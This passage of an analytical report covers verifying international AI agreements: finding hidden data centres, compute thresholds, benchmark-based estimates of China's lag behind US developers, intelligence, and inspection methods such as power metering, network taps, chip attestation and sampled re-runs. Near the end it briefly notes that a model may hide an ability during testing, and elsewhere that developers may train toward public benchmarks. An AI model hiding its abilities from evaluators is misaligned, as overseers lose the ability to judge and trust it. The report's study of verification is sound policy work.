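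The evidence for the 10-megawatt line comes mainly from a small test by Joshua Clymer, who published a program for recognising data centres in 2025. The program caught every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The test may also overstate the program's ability, since recognising a data centre in an image somebody has already chosen is easier than searching a whole country for one.

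Electricity records could help identify data centres, which draw a large and steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. The number of candidates also rises steeply as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A rival's electricity companies are also unlikely to give an outsider their records.

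All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten stress that nobody knows by how much. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. The chip accounts set a separate upper limit, because a hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are missing from them, but that limit is still high, at about a million chips.

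Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They add that developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, which makes the size of any single building less informative. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments could track every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began. But tracking chips that closely requires help from the companies that make and install them, and usually inspections.

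### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that analysts screen 1,000 data centres, five of which house hidden training projects. Their method flags 90 percent of the hidden projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sites. On average it flags 4.5 of the five hidden projects and about 50 of the 995 ordinary sites. The share of flags that are real is

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.75) ≈ 8 percent.

A government that accused its rival based on a single flag would be wrong about 11 times out of 12, even though the method is right about most sites. Hidden projects are so rare that even a small error rate among ordinary sites produces far more false flags than correct ones. The problem gets worse as the search extends to smaller buildings. With the same method and five hidden projects among 10,000 sites, less than 1 percent of the flags would be correct.

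A second method that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would help a lot. If the analysts acted only when both methods flagged a site, about 62 percent of the sites they acted on would be real projects, and they would still catch four of the five projects on average. But the mistakes have to be unrelated. Two programs that both analyze cooling equipment would probably misclassify the same buildings, whereas a satellite image and a record of chip purchases are less likely to be wrong about the same site.

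Finding nothing is not conclusive either, because the first method alone has about a 41 percent chance of missing at least one of the five projects. Analysts therefore have to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely and a clean result as grounds for limited confidence.

### What compute says about capability

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, running for 90 days at 40 percent of its peak speed, delivers

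100,000 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of that, and that some of them advanced the frontier. At the same utilisation, a cluster of about 32,000 H100-equivalents could deliver 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents could make up more than 600 such clusters, and the million or so unaccounted for about 30.

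Even 32,000 may be an overestimate. Epoch AI rates chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise kind that it believes most leading developers now use for training. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed the formula assumes, so a developer with the same utilisation would need only 16,000.

How visible a cluster of 32,000 would be depends on its chips.

| Site | H100-equivalents per megawatt | IT power for 32,000 H100-equivalents |
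|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | about 480 | 67 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | about 840 | 38 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | about 2,300 | 14 MW |

A rival that must use less efficient chips needs a larger site that gives off more heat, so export controls make its largest projects easier to see but also give it more reason to hide them. With the chips Google is expected to have in 2028, a cluster with the same computing power would be only slightly above the 10-megawatt threshold. A patient developer could stay at the threshold with today's hardware, since 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

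Better algorithms lower the requirement further. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, then after about eight months 10,000 H100-equivalents will be enough to match such a model in 90 days. If it rises threefold a year, reaching that point will take about 13 months. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a treaty's enforcement to fail.

Kaplan's disclosure also weakens rules based on training compute. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the models their safety laws cover, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the figure to 10²⁵. A cluster of 3,200 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If its chips were H100s, it would use about three megawatts, which is in the range where Clymer's program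 failed. A domestic regulator can ask a company how much compute it used, but a foreign observer would have little chance of finding such a run.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could now match it with 10²⁶. If so, the most capable models still need clusters that satellites can find, though the margin is shrinking. According to the IT之家 article, Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently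 than its competitors, so a rival with the same chips might produce a weaker model.

Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was the better model because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is in Kaplan's view a much better guide to capability, though a flawed basis for limits. Outsiders cannot see it unless the developer publishes it.

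Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. An observer therefore learns more by tracking the size and growth of a rival's total stock of compute than by looking for one enormous training run. A developer with only 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a small stock can rule out some training runs. A large stock shows only what a developer could do. If Huawei ran all of Horinger as a single cluster, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, but it could instead use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and an observer would see little difference in the cooling towers.

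## Judging a rival's capability from outside

Chip counts give a rough idea of what a rival could build, but an observer can test the rival's released models to find out what it has built. Testers can run an open-weight model themselves without the developer seeing their questions. To test a closed model, they usually have to send their questions to the developer, which can read them and close the account.

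### Government tests

The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar at hacking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

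To put models on one scale, CAISI borrows a method from the design of school exams. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91 percent chance.

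Giving each model a single overall score lets evaluators compare models that took different tests, but it can hide uneven abilities like GLM-5.2's. On a set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent, the same as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in May. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

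Two weeks later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of their choice on the target, in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and K3 managed it in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

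K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders, but a model well behind the leaders may still be able to break into a small, badly protected company. These results are preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements allowed the testers to run only a few evaluations.

### From scores to months

A capability lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of performance and a rival reaching it:

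lag = release date of the rival's model − release date of the first leading model with the same score.

Two models rarely have the same score, so analysts usually estimate the lag from the models with the nearest scores. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. On Artificial Analysis's index, it scored between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) therefore put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks much as CAISI does, K3's provisional score fell between those of two OpenAI models from early February and early March, implying a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

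An analyst can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. This makes the estimate depend less on when models happened to be released, but it can hide a real break in the trend. For K3, this method gave a gap of 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 months on the second.

These lags are backward-looking, and a rival may need much longer to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about 11 months after its release. Moonshot and Z.ai might match it in just under nine months if their own trends continued.

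A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. The leaders were therefore gaining about two points a month. If they doubled their pace, a rival that stayed four months behind would soon trail by 16 points.

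### Why the estimates disagree

Most published estimates of the lag compare the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American. Raschka, Edwards and Emberson compared general ability, as did Mozilla, whose figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* give separate estimates for hacking. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a mix of general and hacking tasks.

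| Source | Rival models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General, including hacking | 6 |
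| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, including hacking | 8 |
| IFP, August 2026 | Chinese models | General | 8 |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread in estimates. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, but yaroslavvb calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that it was only 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. According to scaling01, more than half of that index consisted of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* explains that CAISI also tested hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro was weak.

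Models tend to appear further behind on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 scores, put open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models towards a public test, deliberately or by accident. But the private benchmarks also differed from the public ones in other ways, so such training may not explain the whole difference.

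The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, understandably, since the commerce secretary announced CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek with the words "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But CAISI later estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, at six months overall and about four in hacking, and the British institute's range for hacking is consistent with CAISI's estimate.

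A rival's lag is usually shortest just after it releases a model. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis then changed its index and added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

The estimate of three or four months is probably more useful to a business choosing a model for everyday work, but a government worried about cyberattacks should pay more attention to the gap of six or seven months in hacking. Forecasts of when the gap will close are much less reliable. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If that continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. On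 scaling01's trend lines for Epoch AI's index, Chinese models never catch up.

### What testing misses

Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Nobody outside the company could have tested it in those weeks. scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back even stronger models when K3 appeared. If so, the American lead was longer than the tests indicated. A Chinese developer could also hold models back, in which case the tests would overstate the American lead.

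Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but none of the 35 tested hacking, biology or long documents. In August, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Two months later, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. Both claims may be true, because a model that leads on one benchmark can trail on most others.

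Testers can also underestimate a model by using it badly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also ran its agents on a fixed budget, and a determined attacker might spend more. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, though not the world's best model, used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

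A benchmark score does not show how a developer achieved it. One company may have discovered a better training method, while another may have reached the same score by training its model on a competitor's answers. The first company is more likely to keep improving if outsiders cut off its access to other models.

### Papers, prices and people

Publications are the best public evidence about methods, but American developers now publish much less. In 2020 OpenAI described the design, training recipe and data of its GPT-3 model in detail. IFP wants companies to publish openly again, at least for general findings about how AI improves. DeepSeek still publishes long technical papers, so Americans can study its methods more easily than it can study theirs.

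Prices give a rough idea of efficiency. If a developer sells answers at a profit, the price is an upper limit on what they cost to produce. But a company may sell below cost to win customers, and then a low price is evidence of its finances more than of its technology.

Customers and partners sometimes inadvertently reveal information about a developer's models. Michael Truell, who runs the programming-tool company Cursor, indicated that Cursor's new model, with 1.5 trillion parameters, was similar in size to Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published those sizes, but scaling01 still had to guess which versions Truell meant.

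Job advertisements and staff moves can show where a developer plans to put its effort. They will become less informative as AI systems take over research, because a company could then expand its research without hiring. Employees can also speak publicly about their employers' progress. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to pace automated AI research, on the grounds that their employers were close to fully automating it. IFP points out that the letter offered no specific evidence for this, but it does show that many people with inside knowledge were willing to put their names to the claim. Employees of Chinese companies would probably risk more by doing the same.

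### The DeepSeek surprise

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. On November 20, DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model and said it matched o1's preview version on two maths benchmarks. In late December, DeepSeek released V3, the general model it later used to build R1. The accompanying paper described V3's design and estimated that its final training run cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025.

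About a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, and on January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) suggests that R1 was a shock partly because it came only four months after o1.

Investors and politicians were slow to notice something that specialists had been able to read about for two months. It is not publicly known whether US intelligence agencies had warned officials. On the public evidence, the failure was mostly in interpreting the available information.

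Estimates of DeepSeek's lag would not have given much warning of R1, and the November preview was a better guide. By yaroslavvb's measure, V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out, the widest gap on record. *How far behind are open models?* found the gap at its narrowest around the release of R1, only a month later. The two analyses used different tests, so the real swing was probably smaller. But DeepSeek had adopted a new training method, and scores from its earlier models could not show what that method would do.

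People still disagree about what R1 proved. The $5.6 million figure covered only the final training of V3 and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips, so it understates the cost of building a company like DeepSeek. Nobody outside the company knows how much it gained from using the answers of American models. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, credits DeepSeek with moving to reasoning models faster than many American developers. However, NIST's 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

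In July 2026, K3 became the latest model to stun developers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) paired that estimate with K3's release ten weeks later, implying that the estimate was out of date. But K3's strengths were in other areas, and Epoch AI's October figure for the gap in hacking falls within Amodei's range.

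Better measurement may not prevent the next surprise. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that evaluations have consistently put China months behind, while Americans have kept describing it as catching up. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

### Secret intelligence

Intelligence agencies have the best chance of learning about an unreleased model. IFP proposes a joint American mission on Chinese technology. It would bring together, in one place and under one leadership, staff from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, the CIA, which recruits human sources, and the FBI, which hunts foreign spies. The mission would watch the developers, Chinese regulators, chip companies and the firms that provide the developers' computer services.

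Analysts in other agencies could read the raw intercepts and agents' reports, and private AI specialists would help interpret them. The mission would warn senior officials when a Chinese project posed an imminent risk, somebody was evading export controls, or a developer was ignoring its safety commitments. This would address the weakness that DeepSeek exposed, because a technical clue is of little use until it reaches somebody who understands it. However, the risk of leaks would rise, since many more people would see material that could identify a source. Chinese companies could also deceive American spies, just as IFP wants American companies to mislead foreign ones.

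IFP also recommends that the agencies develop ways to monitor compute without China's cooperation. Arms-control negotiators call such methods national technical means. They include satellites and intercepted communications, and for AI they would build on the chip counts and satellite searches that researchers already do. IFP lists this among its proposals on verification. It helps with verification because a government with its own estimate of a rival's chips can compare it with what the rival declares.

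Much less is public about how China watches American developers. Its companies measure their models against American ones, as Moonshot did with K3 and Z.ai did when it placed GLM-5.2 between two versions of Claude. The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation. Anyone who collects enough answers to copy a model this way also learns a good deal about what it can do. Some cases involve insiders. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

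China can also use an easier source, which is what American developers publish. Their safety reports and securities filings are open to readers in Beijing, and Anthropic published the date its employees gained access to Mythos Preview. American observers have less of this kind of material on Chinese companies, but they can download many of those companies' models.

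## Verification with the rival's consent

Satellites and sales records can show roughly how many chips a rival has, and tests can show what its released models do, but none of these shows what the chips are computing today. Spies sometimes find out, but in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that espionage can give a government reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. A rival that consents to verification can supply those details itself. It declares what it owns and what it is doing, and the other side checks the declaration by agreed procedures.

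Consent also makes a later refusal informative. Once a government has agreed to admit inspectors, turning them away is itself a violation, and other governments can treat it as a sign of a more serious one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Four ways to cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic account of what inspectors would have to check. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and divides verification into four subgoals, each of which blocks a way of cheating.

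| Subgoal | Cheating it should catch |
|---|---|
| Declared work took place as described | Describing a training run as customer service |
| Declared work obeys the rules | Declaring forbidden work and hoping that nobody notices |
| Declared data centres do no other large-scale work | Running an extra project on declared chips |
| No large data centres are missing from the declaration | Building a hidden one |

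A rival needs only one of these methods to work, and will sensibly choose the one inspectors are least likely to detect. A regime's chance of detecting a violation is therefore close to its chance of detecting that method.

Suppose that inspectors always notice forbidden work that the rival declares, and that they have a 95 percent chance of detecting a false description, a 90 percent chance of detecting extra work on declared chips, and a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The rival will build the hidden data centre, and the inspectors will find it about 30 percent of the time. Raising the chance of detecting a false description to 99 percent would not change this.

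If the inspectors search again each year, and each search is independent of the others, their chance of finding the site within three years is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent.

This is probably too optimistic. If a search fails because the site is under a mountain, the same search will probably fail again next year. Three years is also long enough for twelve training runs of 90 days each. Using different methods at the same time would be better. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing the site within a year, together they would have a 66 percent chance.

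Baker and colleagues point out two exceptions to the rule. First, a rival could combine small violations, for example by using a few unaccounted-for chips in declared data centres and a small hidden site. They suggest leaving a margin for this, such as setting each subgoal's threshold at half the overall limit. Second, the route that is hardest to detect may also be very expensive, so the rival might choose a riskier one.

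A 30 percent chance of detection may still be enough to deter cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring system, borrows a condition from cryptography. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If a violation has a 30 percent chance of being detected, the penalty must be more than 3.3 times the gain to deter it. Trade sanctions might be enough to deter a rival seeking a modest commercial advantage, but probably not one that expected a permanent lead.

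### One declared data centre

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Both could keep developing AI, but neither could secretly train a very large model. Daley thinks such a deal is plausible only if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent, because a country that expected this of its own lead would lose by warning its rival.

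Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer declares a data centre with 32,000 H100s. The developer says that for the past 90 days the chips have been used only to answer customers' questions. If they had been used to train a model instead, they could just about have reached the limit.

| Check | What it can prove | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and inspection | How much computing the site can do | Location, equipment, bottlenecks |
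| Power metering | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Busy periods, breakdowns |
| Network metering | That nobody has altered the records of traffic | Timing and volume of traffic, or its content if the equipment leaks |
| On-chip attestation | Which software the chips ran | Code and model weights, if somebody breaks the chip's security |
| Re-running a sample | That the sampled jobs match the log | Code, weights and customers' data, if the test room leaks |
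| Model tests | That a particular model has certain abilities | The model's strengths and weaknesses |

Inspectors begin by counting the chips and comparing the total with the manufacturer's records. They then install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could do this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions, so an agreement could also require the developer to divide the site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The site could still serve customers but could not train a large model efficiently. Inspectors could confirm the division by looking at the cables, without seeing any code.

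Power meters then help to account for the chips' time. In 90 days, 32,000 chips provide about 69 million chip-hours. If the meters and the developer's log leave 5 percent of those hours unexplained, the developer could have hidden a training run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is comfortably below the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, the same 5 percent would be enough for a forbidden run every 180 days, so lower limits need more precise accounting. Power use alone is also a poor guide to what the chips are doing, because a developer can try to make training look like serving users.

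Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, provide a better record. In the working draft's design, the tap sends the other government only a hash, a short code computed from the data. Nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the hash. The developer keeps the data but cannot later alter them without detection, because any change would produce a different hash.

Inspectors could also get evidence from the chips themselves. Secure boot, which some chips already have, prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software, and a secret key inside the chip can sign a statement of what it ran. This could give inspectors the most detailed view, but China would have to trust Nvidia's chips, for example, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon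 without altering its layout, which makes the change nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Anyone who extracted the secret key could also forge the chip's statements. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions of these features.

To check the log, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The developer puts the matching data into a sealed computer room on its own site, where machines repeat the work and compare the results. The machine that repeats a job does not know the declared result, so it cannot simply copy it. Only the verdict leaves the room. If a fraction f of the logged jobs is false and the inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false job is

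1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

To hide a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in this data centre, the developer would have to falsify about 1 percent of its log. If the jobs were all the same size, 300 random checks would expose at least one false job 95 percent of the time. Sampling therefore requires few checks, but it only tests logged work, so the inspectors still need the power meters to find out whether the chips did anything else.

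If the developer declares a training run, the inspectors may also want to test the model. They first have to confirm they have the right one, since a developer could submit a weaker model. They can compare a hash of the tested model's weights with a hash recorded during training or use. Testing in a sealed environment can keep the inspectors' questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the inspectors. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

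The tests are less reliable than the arrangements around them. A model may hide an ability, so a low score does not prove that the ability is missing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report adds that in 2026 AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. MIRI campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development.

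### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, but the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The talks failed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the tests that most needed inspection.

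Daley explains that the numbers three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt to accept and how much spying to risk, since an inspector who looks for evidence of a test can also see other things. No seismologist had calculated that three inspections were too few and seven were enough. Opponents of the ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

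An AI agreement would raise the same problem. Engineers might establish that inspectors have a 66 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre within three years, but they could not say whether that was good enough. A government that feared a surprise more than espionage might accept more intrusive inspections, while one that feared espionage more might prefer no agreement.

Daley argues that better technology could make agreement harder. A developer that reports only its total chip use may still reveal how often it runs experiments, especially if the other side combines the reports with satellite images and job advertisements. The other side can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Fearing such spying, the developer's government offers less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand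 more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, because a system that proved compliance and revealed nothing else would remove the conflict between openness and secrecy. They acknowledge that no real system will be perfect. No experiment has yet shown whether engineers can build one that comes close enough while a hostile state is attacking it.

### What could work within a few years

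Harack and colleagues compared what governments could verify if they started immediately with what they might verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable at once | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
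| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They made these judgements under deliberately difficult assumptions. Developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms would improve quickly, and treaties might have to cover secret military work. Their conclusion that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years is therefore encouraging, but it depends on political will and concerns designs that mostly do not exist yet.

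Adding new security features to AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and then replace much of the world's stock. Devices outside the chips, such as network taps, might take only several months of concentrated work, since they can use simpler components. Harack and colleagues would pair these devices with a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together. It would run the compliance checks without letting either side see the other's data. Harack and colleagues add that the cost of installing such a system on a large scale is unknown.

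The working draft proposes that each side use its own machines to check the same data, with no result leaving the room until the machines agree. This would avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Under the proposal, both sides would have to trust only simple parts, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, which inspectors can examine or take apart. The design is still on paper, but the goal is a system that governments could install in weeks or months for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

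Verification technology as a whole is immature. Governments could already send inspectors, install cameras, interview staff and reward whistleblowers. But Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably evade the checks on chips and networks until researchers make substantial progress.

A convincing demonstration would need a working data centre with thousands of chips and ordinary customers. One team of experts would try to hide a training run there, while another would try to steal the developer's secrets through the monitoring equipment. The organisers would have to report how often the inspectors detected the hidden run, how much information leaked and how much the monitoring slowed the chips. Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand which attacks to test, and that independent groups repeat the experiments. The test should include both Nvidia and Huawei chips,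 since an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover both.

Two other results, how early the inspectors find the run and how many false alarms occur, would matter as much as the detection rate. If the inspectors find the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have evidence of a violation but no warning. The working draft expects a full system to check millions of jobs a day, so even if only one check in a million failed for an innocent reason, such as a computer error, there would be several false alarms every day. Without an agreed way to trace each alarm to its cause, the parties would soon accuse each other of cheating because of these errors.

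Governments can begin such tests before there is a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is advancing too quickly for a twenty-year effort, so Daley proposes short rounds of joint testing, which could start unofficially.

### Rules on research

An agreement meant to last might also have to restrict research, which is harder to verify than hardware. A data centre's size and heat make it easier to find, but Barnett found that many algorithmic improvements need no more than eight H100s to develop. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Researchers can also carry ideas to another laboratory.

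Inspectors would also have to classify the developer's research, which is harder than recognising a chip. The same experiment might make a model safer, cheaper to run or more capable, and its effects may not be clear in advance. Negotiators would have to define which research is permitted, and inspectors would have to apply that definition to code the developer wants to keep secret.

Other features of AI research make the task easier. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, which is few enough to monitor. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test their ideas. Most people and investors would probably obey a legal ban. Scher guesses that effort on advanced AI research would fall to 1–10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

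Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help, in four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | Automated review of code, registration of research plans, auditors inside companies |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what users ask models to do |
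| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI that can do AI research, protecting algorithms |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For instance, preventing the spread of an algorithm makes a violation less likely but does not help anyone detect one.

Whistleblowers and intelligence are probably the best means of finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. These offers would work best against large projects, where many people know the secret, though a small, loyal team might keep it for years.

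Inspectors could also ask for the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right and does not allow the inspected country to refuse. No member has ever used it, so even a strong legal right may be too politically damaging to use.

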